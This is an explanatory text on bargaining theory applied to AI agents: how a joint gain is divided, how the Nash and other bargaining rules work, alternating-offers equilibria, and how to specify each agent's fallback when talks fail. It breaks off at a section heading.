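# Bargaining among AI agents: dividing joint gains and setting the disagreement point

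## The bargaining problem between two agents

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from cooperating try to agree on terms, such as a price or a wage. Software agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal for someone with little supervision, can also bargain. One company's purchasing agent might haggle with another company's sales agent, or two agents might negotiate how to divide hours on a shared computer. The terms each side can hold out for depend largely on how it would fare without a deal. Anyone who designs or judges such negotiations also needs to know this, but it is often hard to find out.

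*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) illustrates the bargaining problem with the sale of a house. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so both want to trade. But each extra pound Mohan pays goes to Aruna, so she wants a higher price and he wants a lower one.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave bargaining theory its modern form. It describes a bargaining situation using only the results that two individuals could reach together and the result if they did not cooperate. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), a thesis on programs that learn from rewards, defines the problem for artificial agents in the same way.

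### Payoffs, agreements and fallbacks

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. Gambles have utilities too. In an example of Nash's, Mr. Smith knows that a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. If the Buick has a utility of 4 for him and the Cadillac 10, the toss has a utility of 7, the average of the two weighted by their probabilities. Such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences are consistent in a few basic ways, but their scale is arbitrary. If a function u describes an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. A utility of 60 for one agent and 40 for another therefore does not show that the first is doing better. Comparing agents this way requires a common unit, such as money. Below, an agent's payoff is its utility from an outcome, or an amount of money if the agent values every unit of money equally.

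*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains how to model a real negotiation as a bargaining problem. The analyst first identifies the possible agreements and the result of disagreement. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff that the country will charge on imports from the Union. Each possible tariff rate is a possible agreement, and if the two sides disagree, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. The analyst then estimates how much each side values each outcome and plots the outcomes as points on a graph, with one side's payoff on each axis.

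The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the agents can reach by agreement. An agent's fallback is what it gets without an agreement, and the disagreement point, which many writers call the threat point, consists of both agents' fallbacks. A bargaining rule assigns one division to each combination of feasible set and disagreement point.

Theorists usually let the agents agree on lotteries too. A couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, and for each of them the toss is worth the average of the two outings. Lotteries with different odds fill in the straight line between any two points of the feasible set, so the set has no dents or gaps.

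An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other feasible outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. If two agents settle on any other outcome, at least one of them could have done better without hurting the other. Neither agent has a reason to accept less than its fallback because, as Kıbrıs points out, an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any agent can bring about the disagreement point alone by refusing.

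This model treats two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point as the same problem, so every rule of this type gives them the same answer, however different their circumstances. Kıbrıs records this as a standing criticism of the theory. It matters a good deal for fallbacks, since we cannot tell from a disagreement payoff alone whether the agent would do badly without a deal because its product is poor or because the other side has promised to ruin it.

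Nash also deliberately made strong assumptions. His bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences, and neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. He dropped the last assumption three years later, when *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations where threats play a role. The assumption of full information is harder to drop, and few real deployments will come close to meeting it.

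### Dividing 100 between two agents

Suppose that agents A and B can earn 100 together. Alone, A earns 30 and B earns 10, so the disagreement point is (30, 10). The joint gain is what they can earn together beyond the sum of what they earn alone, which is 100 − 30 − 10 = 60. A should refuse anything below 30 and B anything below 10, so the acceptable divisions range from 30 for A and 70 for B to 90 for A and 10 for B. These assumptions alone do not determine which division within this wide range the agents should choose.

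The simplest proposal is to split the joint gain equally. Each agent receives its fallback plus 30, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. If we measure each agent's payoff from its own fallback, both start at zero and can divide the 60 in any way, so their positions are identical. A rule that distributes the whole gain and treats agents in identical positions alike must therefore give each of them 30. Nash reached the same result for bargainers who can pay each other, with both making the same money profit.

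Write T for the total and a and b for the fallbacks of A and B. The joint gain is T − a − b, and A receives

a + (T − a − b) / 2 = (T + a − b) / 2,

that is, half of the total plus A's fallback minus B's fallback. B receives (T + b − a) / 2. In the example A gets (100 + 30 − 10) / 2 = 60.

Under the formula, each agent's share depends on both fallbacks. If A's fallback rises from 30 to 40, A's share rises to 65, though the agents still earn 100 together. A's share also rises to 65 if B's fallback instead falls from 10 to 0. Every unit of error in a fallback moves half a unit from one agent to the other, so each agent has a reason to overstate its own fallback and to understate or actually reduce its counterpart's.

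Muthoo's house sale works the same way once both sides have fallbacks. He supposes that the housing market might pick up during the talks and end the chance of a deal. Aruna would then sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000, and Mohan would find another house at a profit of £7,000. That leaves £10,000 of the original £20,000 to bargain over, and the price has to lie between £53,000 and £63,000. An equal split of the £10,000 gives a price of £58,000. The price would be £60,000 without the fallbacks, so Mohan's better fallback saves him £2,000.

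Sometimes two agents have no joint gain to divide. Manea (2016), in *Cooperative Games*, considers two players who can split $1 and who could get p and q on their own. Both could accept a division that gives the first at least p and the second at least q, but no such division exists if p + q exceeds 1. If A could earn 70 alone and B 40, the two should not make a deal for 100, and an agent that reports failure in that case has acted correctly.

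An outside option is an alternative that an agent can take by leaving the talks, such as buying from another supplier. For Aruna, it might be a firm offer from a second buyer. Muthoo distinguishes this from what Aruna enjoys while the talks continue, which is the use of her house. An agent's income during a dispute can differ widely from its income after walking out, and either could serve as its fallback.

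An agent's reservation value is the worst terms it should accept, given its fallback or outside option. In the example, A's reservation value is 30, but it would be 45 if another partner were willing to pay A that much.

An agent makes a threat when it says it will hurt the other agent unless that agent concedes, and it would have no other reason to take the harmful action. For example, A is making a threat if it says it will flood B's servers with requests unless B improves its offer, but is describing an outside option if it says it will sell to another customer instead. Both statements concern what the agents get without a deal, and the split formula has no term for the difference between them.

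### When payoff can change hands

The formula assumes transferable utility, meaning that agents can move payoff between themselves one for one, as with money. *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games* distinguishes transferable utility, which is a requirement on each player's utility function, from side payments, which are part of the rules of the game. For example, two scheduling agents inside one company might value machine hours in the same way but have no account from which to pay each other.

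Nash's own example shows what difference payments make. Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them and have no money. If they don't trade, each keeps his own things. Under Nash's theory, Bill gives Jack his book, whip, ball and bat in exchange for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By the utilities that Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack because, without money, any other way left to give Jack a little more would lose Bill more utility.

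If the same numbers are dollars and the two can pay each other, the ball should stay with Bill. He can swap his book alone for the pen, the toy and the knife, which gains him $18 and leaves Jack where he started, and then pay Jack $9. Each ends up $9 ahead, and the joint gain rises from $17 to $18. With payments, the agents can first choose whatever makes the total largest and then divide it. Without payments, their choice of what to do also determines how much each gets, and "split the gain equally" has no obvious meaning because the two gains may not share a unit.

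### Which division is right, and which one a procedure produces

Theorists take two approaches to dividing a joint gain. In the axiomatic approach, they list properties that a good division should have and look for the rules that satisfy them. The argument above for giving A and B 30 each was axiomatic. Different lists of properties lead to different rules, such as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, and these can give different divisions when utility is not transferable.

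A designer will mostly read an axiomatic rule as advice, or as an instruction to an arbitrator, but Kıbrıs notes that Nash meant his rule as a prediction of what rational bargainers would do. The rule fails as a prediction if real negotiators reach different outcomes, but it can still work as a recommendation if the parties find its results acceptable.

The strategic approach specifies a bargaining procedure (who may make offers, in what order, and how much agents lose by delay) and derives the division that self-interested agents would reach under it. The best-known procedure is the alternating-offers game that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a compact derivation of the resulting division. Two agents take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, and each refusal multiplies the pie's value by a discount factor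 δ between 0 and 1. Let s be the share that a proposer can secure. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and secures s then, which is worth δs now. The proposer therefore has to offer δs and keeps the rest, so s = 1 − δs, which gives s = 1 / (1 + δ).

Suppose A and B bargain in this way over their joint gain of 60, A makes the first offer, and refusals don't reduce their fallbacks. If each refusal halves the remaining gain, A takes two thirds of the 60, or 40, and finishes with 70 in total. If each refusal reduces the remaining gain by one per cent, A takes 30.15 and finishes with 60.15. As the loss from each refusal approaches zero, the outcome approaches the equal split that the axiomatic argument supports.

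The two approaches agree only when both agents are equally patient. In Muthoo's account, if Aruna can wait and Mohan desperately needs a house, they would settle near £69,000, which leaves Mohan almost none of the £20,000 surplus. A program does not tire of haggling, but the company using it may have a deadline. Garrido-Merchán adds that the first-mover advantage comes from the protocol, so training cannot remove it, and that a negotiation result means very little without the protocol and the discount factor. Designers can impose a rule if they control the final division, but if they control only the channel through which the agents exchange offers, they have to work out what division will result.

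### What is particular to software agents

Software agents differ from human bargainers in several ways that bear on the disagreement point. They act for principals, the people or organisations they represent, as Anthropic's models did in its Project Deal. The relevant fallback is the principal's, and the agent may have a poor idea of it. Baumann recalls the principal-agent problem, in which someone who decides on another's behalf may have different interests. Agents can also be copied. A principal can run the same program in a hundred talks at once, which improves its outside options, and a counterpart who obtains a copy can rehearse against it until they learn its reservation value. The owner of a language-model agent can configure it with a prompt, a written instruction such as "accept nothing below 70", so a firm stance takes only one sentence to set and is weak evidence of a good fallback.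 Software agents may also be able to show each other how they decide by disclosing their code or instructions, whereas people cannot disclose their intentions in this way. This is easiest to imagine for short programs, because a counterpart with a full copy of a large neural network could still struggle to predict what it will do in a new situation.

### The decisions that a designer has to make

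Garrido-Merchán observes that the designer of such a system must specify each agent's fallback but usually leaves it implicit. In the running example, a programmer who leaves both fallbacks at zero gets a division of 50 and 50, in which A gains 20 and B gains 40. The fallback is one of a series of choices, and their order matters because each choice constrains the later ones.

1. Establish who each agent's principal is and in what unit to measure payoffs.
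2. List the agreements that the agents can make, and settle whether they may pay each other or draw lots.
3. Choose a bargaining rule or, where nobody can impose one, the procedure for making offers.
4. Specify each agent's fallback. A's 30 might be its income during the talks, its income after they collapse, or another partner's best offer.
5. Decide whether a threat may change the fallbacks that enter the rule.
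6. Find a way to learn fallbacks that only the agents or their principals know, given that A gains 5 for every 10 that it adds to its claim.
7. Decide what an agent should do when its counterpart follows a different idea of a fair division.
8. Settle which commitments the agents may make, a commitment being a restriction that an agent puts on its own later choices and that others can rely on, and what happens if the talks fail anyway.
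9. Check whether anyone else belongs in the deal, since a third agent gives each of the first two someone new to leave with.
10. Test the agents against counterparts that are more stubborn, less honest or less capable than the designer expects.

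## Choosing a rule to divide the gains

If two agents can pay each other and value every unit of money equally, the choice of rule makes little difference. In the running example, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all split the joint gain equally, which gives 60 to A and 40 to B. The utilitarian rule maximizes only the total, so it accepts any division of the 100. The four rules can lead to different outcomes when payments are impossible, or when an extra unit of money is worth less to an agent that already has a lot.

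A second example shows the differences. A and B must divide one day of computing time and cannot pay each other. A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. A's utility is x, so every hour is worth the same to A. B's utility is √(1 − x), so B's first hours are worth more to it than its last. B is also risk-averse, because half a day for certain gives it a utility of 0.71, while a coin toss for the whole day gives it an expected utility of only 0.5. Both agents get a utility of 0 if the talks fail.

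In the formulas below, u and v are the payoffs of A and B from an agreement, and a and b are their fallbacks.

### The Nash rule

The Nash rule picks the agreement with the largest product of gains over the fallbacks:

maximise (u − a)(v − b).

In the example, the product is x√(1 − x), which is largest when x = 2(1 − x), so x = 2/3. A gets two thirds of the day and B gets the remaining third, which gives B a utility of 0.577.

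Nash derived the product from axioms, of which Kıbrıs states four. The agreement must be Pareto-efficient. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both agents must get the same payoff (symmetry). Changing the unit or zero point of one agent's utility must not change which agreement is chosen (scale invariance). If some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the agents must still choose it (contraction independence, better known as independence of irrelevant alternatives). Nash defended this last condition by arguing that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to promise to ignore some of the others.

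A short proof shows that only the product rule meets these conditions. We set both fallbacks to zero and find the agreement with the largest product of utilities. Scale invariance lets us rescale each agent's utility so that this agreement is worth 1 to each of them, at the point (1, 1). In the example, we multiply A's utility by 1.5 and B's by √3.

After this stretching, no feasible point has payoffs that add up to more than 2. Suppose there were one at (1 + p, 1 + q), with p + q above zero. Lotteries make every point on the line between it and (1, 1) feasible. A small step t along that line gives a product of

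(1 + tp)(1 + tq) = 1 + t(p + q) + t²pq,

which exceeds 1 if t is small enough. But (1, 1) already had the largest product, so no such point exists. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose upper edge lies on the line u + v = 2. In the larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave only (1, 1). Shrinking back to the original set does not remove (1, 1), so by contraction independence it is the answer there as well.

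Critics of the Nash rule mostly attack contraction independence, because it can leave an agent worse off when the available options improve. Suppose that two agents, A and B, with fallbacks of 0 can reach the payoffs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), and lotteries between them. The Nash rule selects (0.75, 0.75). Now add an option worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B. Whatever payoff A receives, B could now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash rule selects the new option, and B's payoff drops from 0.75 to 0.7. An agent that foresees such a loss has a reason not to disclose new options.

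### The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms, which again leaves a single rule. It gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Let u* be the best payoff that A could get while B still receives its fallback, and v* the best payoff for B while A receives its own. The rule picks the efficient agreement at which

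(u − a) / (u* − a) = (v − b) / (v* − b).

Either agent could have the whole day of computing time, so each agent's best possible payoff is 1. The condition becomes x = √(1 − x), so x is about 0.618. In the example with the new option, the rule raises both agents' payoffs from 0.75 to about 0.77.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaces contraction independence with monotonicity. This condition requires that if the feasible set grows and the other agent's best payoff stays the same, an agent must not end up worse off. Kıbrıs's proof runs in the opposite direction to Nash's, from a smaller set to the full one. He rescales the problem so that the fallbacks are 0 and the best payoffs are 1, which puts the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement at some point (k, k). He then takes a smaller symmetric set that contains only (k, k), the fallbacks, each agent's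 best case and the lotteries between them. Efficiency and symmetry select (k, k) there. When he expands the set back to the original, monotonicity implies that neither agent can get less than k. Since (k, k) is efficient, neither can get more without the other getting less, so the agreement is still (k, k).

The main objection to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is that its division depends on each agent's best possible payoff, which nobody expects the agent to get. Suppose an administrator decides that B may never have more than half of the day. B was only getting 38 per cent, so the old division is still possible. But the cap lowers B's best payoff from 1 to 0.707, and the rule then raises A's share from 62 to 73 per cent. The cap doesn't change the division under the Nash rule. An agent facing the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule therefore gains by falsely claiming a high best payoff.

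### The egalitarian and utilitarian rules

The egalitarian rule, which Kalai published in 1977, maximises the smaller of the two gains, u − a and v − b. In most problems this makes the gains equal. In the example, the rule gives x = √(1 − x). This matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule only because both best payoffs are 1.

Kıbrıs shows that the egalitarian rule is the only one that satisfies symmetry, a weak form of efficiency, independence from where each agent's utility scale sets its zero, and a strong monotonicity condition under which no agent ever loses when the feasible set grows. The weak form of efficiency rules out only agreements that both agents could improve on. If A can gain at most 0.4, the rule holds B to 0.4, even where B could gain more without A losing anything. A designer can fix this by distributing the leftover gains afterwards. The larger objection is that equalizing gains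 requires a common unit of utility.

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum u + v. In the example, it gives B more time as long as the next minute is worth more to B than to A. It stops when B has a quarter of the day, so x is 3/4. The rule is efficient, meets contraction independence and treats agents alike regardless of their names.

It also needs a common unit. Unlike the other rules, it can assign an agent less than the agent would get by refusing, because its formula does not include the fallbacks. Kıbrıs notes that a designer can fix this by restricting the choice to agreements that give every agent at least its fallback.

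### Changing the scale, or the fallback

Suppose now that B's utility is 2√(1 − x), which changes its unit but not B's preferences. The Nash product doubles everywhere, so its peak stays at 2/3. B's best payoff doubles along with all its other payoffs, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky fractions do not change either. This calculation and Kıbrıs's survey both show that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule keeps scale invariance, although Garrido-Merchán describes the rule as giving it up.

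The egalitarian condition becomes x = 2√(1 − x), and A's share rises to 0.828. B loses more than half of its time because its gains now look larger. The utilitarian rule instead gives B the whole day, because every minute is worth at least as much to B as to A on the new scale.

The table also shows a different change, in which B keeps its original scale but its fallback rises from 0 to 0.3.

| Rule | A's share | With B's utility doubled | With B's fallback at 0.3 |
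|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.529 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.515 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 | 0.445 |
| Utilitarian | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |

The choice of rule thus affects how much an error in a fallback shifts the division. If B's true fallback is 0 and the designer enters 0.3, A loses 17 percentage points of the day under the egalitarian rule, 14 under the Nash rule and 10 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The utilitarian division does not depend on the fallbacks, so A loses nothing. But if B's true fallback were 0.6, B would still be offered a quarter of the day under the utilitarian rule, which gives it a utility of only 0.5, and it would refuse.

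### Agents with learned reward scores

Developers do not write down a utility function for most AI agents. They often train a reward model, a program that scores outcomes, on people's judgements of which outcomes are better. The size of the scores depends on details of the training, so adding or equalising the scores of two agents from different developers gives a result that depends on arbitrary settings. Kıbrıs similarly points out that the egalitarian rule in general uses payoff functions as more than descriptions of what each party prefers.

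The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules avoid this problem, provided that the same model scores the agreements and the fallback. A reward model trained only on completed deals may give the fallback a meaningless score. Scale invariance does not correct this error, because it changes the gap between the fallback's score and the agreements' scores.

Scale invariance also does not protect against errors in the shape of a utility function. If B hides its risk aversion by claiming that its utility is 1 − x, the Nash rule gives it half of the day rather than a third. According to Kıbrıs, an agent facing the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does better when its opponent is more risk-averse, so each agent gains by appearing less risk-averse than it is. When two agents divide a single good under the Nash rule, the safest claim for both is the least risk-averse one available, and they get equal shares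 whatever their real preferences.

Developers may know only how an agent ranks outcomes, which is not enough to reliably determine even the shape of its utility function. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969, in a theorem Kıbrıs also covers, that with two agents and infinitely many possible agreements, the only rules that depend on rankings alone are those that give one agent everything it wants and the rule that always declares disagreement. More useful rules exist when the list of possible agreements is finite, so a designer who knows little about the agents' utilities has a reason to offer them a short list of options.

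Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, tried to apply the Nash rule where nobody knows the full feasible set. They argue that models trained on human negotiations copy human habits, such as accepting an early offer, and so propose deals that give both sides less than they could get. Their system starts with random numbers and refines them in steps into a pair of payoffs. In the last steps, a correction pushes the pair towards a larger Nash product and away from any payoff below a fallback. Every proposal in their tests respected the fallbacks, but the system takes these as inputs, so the result shows only that the proposals respected the numbers it received. On artificial problems with a known answer, the system scored 99.45 per cent on their measure of closeness to the Nash division. On two collections of human negotiations,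 it scored 88.67 and 54.24 per cent. The lower scores suggest that the rule is much harder to apply to real data than to compute.

### The division that alternating offers produce

Where nobody can impose a rule, the division depends partly on how patient the agents are. The earlier derivation for the alternating-offers game in Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) assumed that both agents were equally patient. With different discount factors, δ₁ for A and δ₂ for B, the derivation takes one more step.

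A and B divide a pie of size 1, and A makes the first offer. Let x be the share that A keeps when A proposes, and y the share that B keeps when B proposes.

1. If B refuses A's offer, B proposes next and keeps y. That is worth δ₂y to B now, so A must offer δ₂y and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y.
2. If A refuses B's offer, A proposes next and keeps x. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − δ₂ + δ₁δ₂x.
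4. Solving for x gives x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If δ₁ is 0.9 and δ₂ is 0.8, A keeps 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.714, and B gets 0.286. If B had made the first offer, A would have received 0.643. A's greater patience gives it well over half in either case, and moving first adds about 7 per cent of the joint gains.

A might try to get more by announcing that it will refuse anything below 0.9. Rubinstein's solution concept, perfect equilibrium, rules out this threat because it requires each agent's plan to be its best choice at every stage of the talks, including stages that the agents never reach. If B offers A 0.7, A does better by accepting, because refusing would bring it 0.714 a round later, which is worth only 0.643 now. B therefore has no reason to believe the announcement unless A can bind itself to it.

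The form of the delay cost matters as much as its size. Rubinstein also considered agents that pay a fixed amount for each round. The two equations become x = 1 − (y − c₂) and y = 1 − (x − c₁), where c₁ and c₂ are the agents' costs per round, and they have no solution unless the costs are equal. Rubinstein proved that if the first proposer has the lower cost, it takes the entire pie. A platform that charges agents a fee per message creates such costs, so in theory a tiny difference in fees could decide the whole division.

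The connection to the Nash rule appears when delay costs little. Take the example of the computing day, and let each refusal multiply both agents' utilities by the same δ. When B proposes, it offers A a share of δx. When A proposes, it must leave B with a utility of δ times what B would get from its own proposal, so √(1 − x) = δ√(1 − δx). Squaring and rearranging gives

x = (1 − δ²) / (1 − δ³).

A gets 0.857 for δ = 0.5, 0.701 for δ = 0.9, and 0.670 for δ = 0.99. The limit as δ approaches 1 is 2/3, which is the Nash division and differs from the divisions under the other three rules. This happens because A's proposal and B's proposal always have the same Nash product, and as δ approaches 1 they converge from opposite sides on the division that maximizes it.

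This result requires equal patience. Suppose that the factors of 0.9 and 0.8 apply to an hour's delay, and the agents exchange offers faster and faster. The first-mover advantage disappears, but A's share approaches 0.679 and not one half. That matches a weighted Nash rule, which Kıbrıs describes as a way to represent unequal bargaining power:

maximise (u − a)^p (v − b)^(1 − p),

with p = 0.679. Nash himself had already supported his axioms with a model of the negotiation process in 1953, in the paper that extended his theory to threats. Such models do not show that the Nash division is fair. They do mean that two equally patient agents have little to gain by leaving a system that imposes it and haggling instead.

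### Goods that cannot be divided

Everything so far relies on lotteries or on a good that the agents can split. Suppose A and B each want permanent use of the same graphics card. Without lotteries, there are three possible outcomes: A gets it, B gets it, or nobody does. At least one agent gains nothing in each outcome, so the product of gains is always zero and the Nash rule ranks giving the card to either agent no higher than giving it to nobody. If lotteries are possible, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both prescribe a fair coin toss.

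In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) objects to the coin toss. An arbitrator with consistent preferences about gambles values a toss at the average of its two results, so the arbitrator cannot prefer the toss to both results. Yet both rules choose the toss over either result. Peitler proposes an axiom requiring that any agreement a rule selects without lotteries remain among its selections when lotteries are available. Standard extensions of both rules break this axiom. Suppose each agent can get up to 1, but only one can get more than 0.4. Without lotteries, the extended Nash rule selects (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1), and the extended Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects (0.4, 0.4). With lotteries, both select (0.7, 0.7) instead.

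Peitler proves that his axiom, together with efficiency, scale invariance and weaker versions of the other usual conditions, leaves only the relative utilitarian rule. With both fallbacks at zero, this rule picks the agreements that

maximise u/u* + v/v*.

This version of the utilitarian rule measures each agent's payoff as a fraction of that agent's best payoff, then adds the fractions. The proof starts from two outcomes, (1, k) and (k, 1), which are equally good by symmetry. The new axiom keeps both in the selection when lotteries are allowed, and a further condition adds every lottery between them. The selection is then a straight line on which u + v is constant, and a weakened form of contraction independence extends this result to other feasible sets. In the computing example, the rule gives A 3/4 of the day, and doubling B's utility scale doesn't change A's share.

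However, the rule often produces ties. Winning the card is each agent's best case, so both allocations score 1 and the rule permits either. When two risk-neutral agents divide money, every efficient division ties, including one that gives a single agent everything. Peitler allows a coin toss as a tie-breaker but objects to risking the card to get one. He imagines a randomising device that destroys the card with probability c and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would use this device for any c below 1, even if it would almost certainly destroy the card. That is a strong argument against tosses that carry such a risk, but a toss without it harms nobody, and principals may accept a loss more easily if they had a chance to win.

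Peitler also designed a procedure for arbitrators who do not know the agents' utilities. Each agent proposes an alternative and claims, for every agent, how good that alternative is on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are two competing proposals, the one with the higher total claim is tested. Each agent in turn can accept the alternative, or reject it and take a gamble that lets it choose any outcome with a probability equal to the claim for that agent. If the claim for an agent was too high, that agent prefers the gamble and the proposal fails. The arbitrator needs no information, but the agents must know each other's utilities, and agents from different developers rarely will.

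### One agent with two owners

Two parties can also share a single AI system and bargain over what it should do. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies this case, with examples ranging from a couple with a household robot to two nations with a powerful AI system. The system could maximise a weighted sum of the owners' utilities, with the owners bargaining over the weights. Critch showed that fixed weights can be inefficient if the owners have different beliefs about the world.

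In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10 per cent chance that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice on seeing red and to Bob on seeing green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan before the robot sees the cake, but no machine that puts fixed weights on their utilities can carry it out.

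Critch's theorem describes every efficient plan for such a machine. The machine must evaluate each owner's interests using that owner's own beliefs. After each observation, it must also multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to the observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the machine observes red, the weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while giving each of them half scores 20. The calculation has the same form as updating a belief on evidence, but it changes how much each owner's interests count.

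The extra gain exists only in the owners' expectations. At most one of them can be right about the sensors. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each owner gets 15 on average from the bet, but would have got 20 from half the cake. Owners who expect their machine to learn a lot may not want one that hands control to whoever made the better forecasts. The theorem assumes that each owner already knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees, which would be unusual if they disagreed only because one had more information.

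Critch states that efficiency does not settle the bargaining problem, since a machine that serves only one owner is also efficient. His theorem does not account for what each owner would get without the joint machine, and he warns that an owner could exaggerate this fallback to get a higher starting weight.

### Which rule for which deployment

Agents that trade for money on behalf of companies can split the joint gain equally. The three rules that use fallbacks all give the same division in this case, so a designer should focus on getting the fallbacks right.

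The Nash rule is the best default for agents that have separately trained scores and cannot pay each other. Its division does not depend on the units of the scores or on an agent's description of an unlikely best case, and patient agents would reach nearly the same division by haggling. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is better if the agents will keep discovering new options and the designer depends on them to report them, but it requires some way to check each agent's claimed best case.

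When a company's own scheduling agents compete for machine hours, the company can measure every agent's payoff in the same unit, such as the cost of a delayed job, and no agent can walk away. The utilitarian rule then gives the company the most value. If the agents belong to departments that need to see equal treatment, the egalitarian rule is a better choice, and it ensures that no department loses when capacity grows.

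When the good is indivisible, the designer should first find out whether the principals can state what they would pay for it. Peitler gives the example of an item worth $100 to one agent and $50 to the other. The utilitarian rule awards it to the first agent, while a rule that ignores scale treats the two claims as equal. If the principals can't state such figures, the relative utilitarian rule with a coin toss for ties is reasonable. If the same good is allocated every day, the agents can treat it as divisible by taking turns.

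On an open marketplace, the designer controls only the protocol. Short rounds and a coin toss to decide who goes first reduce the first mover's advantage. Delay costs proportional to the value of the deal are safer than a fixed fee per message. Differences in the agents' patience will still affect the outcome, including differences that an owner creates through a prompt.

The owners of a shared machine need a rule for setting the starting weights, as well as Critch's method for changing them. They could choose the weights that maximise the Nash product of their expected gains, with each owner's gain calculated from that owner's own beliefs. They must first agree on what each would have without the shared machine, which may be a separate machine built to compete with the other owner's.

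## Specifying what each agent gets if talks fail

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all take each agent's fallback payoff as an input. The designer has to decide what "no agreement" means in the deployment and then estimate what it is worth to each agent. Several meanings are reasonable, and they can lead to different divisions.

Suppose agents A and B work for two companies that run jobs on one shared machine. If they agree on a schedule, they earn 100 in total, which they can divide by paying each other. Last year's schedule, set when B had more work, earned A 35 and B 45. With no schedule, both agents submit jobs as fast as they can and slow each other down, so A earns 30 and B earns 10. B could also hold A to 15 by flooding the machine with useless requests, and A could hold B to 5 the same way. A company that had the machine to itself would earn 45.

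| Meaning of "no agreement" | A's fallback | B's fallback | Equal split of the gain (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade: each has the machine to itself | 45 | 45 | 50 / 50 |
| The payoff each can guarantee itself | 15 | 5 | 55 / 45 |
| Equilibrium of play without a deal | 30 | 10 | 60 / 40 |
| Status quo: last year's schedule continues | 35 | 45 | 45 / 55 |

### Four candidates

The no-trade baseline is what an agent would earn if the other did not exist. It is often the easiest figure to compute because it requires data about only one agent. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026) studies two agents that travel through a network to separate destinations and lose less time at certain points if they pass them together. Each agent's baseline is its fastest route alone, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds. But the agents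 may not take those routes without a deal, because one may save time by changing course to meet the other. On the shared machine, the baseline of 45 is too high because the other company will keep submitting jobs after the talks fail.

The guaranteed payoff is the most that an agent can secure whatever the other does. To compute it, the designer lists the actions open to both agents, finds the worst result that each of A's actions could bring A, and picks the action whose worst result is best. This requires no knowledge of what B wants. The list of actions is short for a simple program but has no clear end for a language-model agent with email and other tools. The guarantee also usually underestimates what A would get if talks failed, since B would have to neglect its own jobs to hold A to 15. It works better as a check, because no agent should accept less than it can guarantee itself.

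A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither agent could do better by changing only its own. If talks fail, the equilibrium is usually the best forecast of what two capable agents will do. To use this forecast, the designer must know both agents' options and payoffs and assume that both choose well. Shedlezki and Agmon prove that their routing problem always has at least one equilibrium, but a game can have several. Each agent may then prefer a different one, which makes choosing the fallback a bargaining problem too.

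Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents that never communicate but cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Since there are no talks that could fail, the disagreement point has to be defined another way. The equilibrium in which nobody cooperates is a natural choice, but Treutlein shows that it can overstate what an agent can count on, because two other agents may cooperate with each other and leave it worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

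The status quo is the easiest fallback to document because the designer can read it off an existing contract. It is the right fallback only if the contract stays in force when the talks fail. It can also make old advantages permanent, because when the agents split the gains equally, their shares always differ by a − b, the difference between their fallbacks. B earned 10 more than A under last year's schedule, so B gets 10 more under the new one and at every later renewal, even though B would earn 20 less than A if the schedule lapsed.

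### Delay, breakdown and outside options

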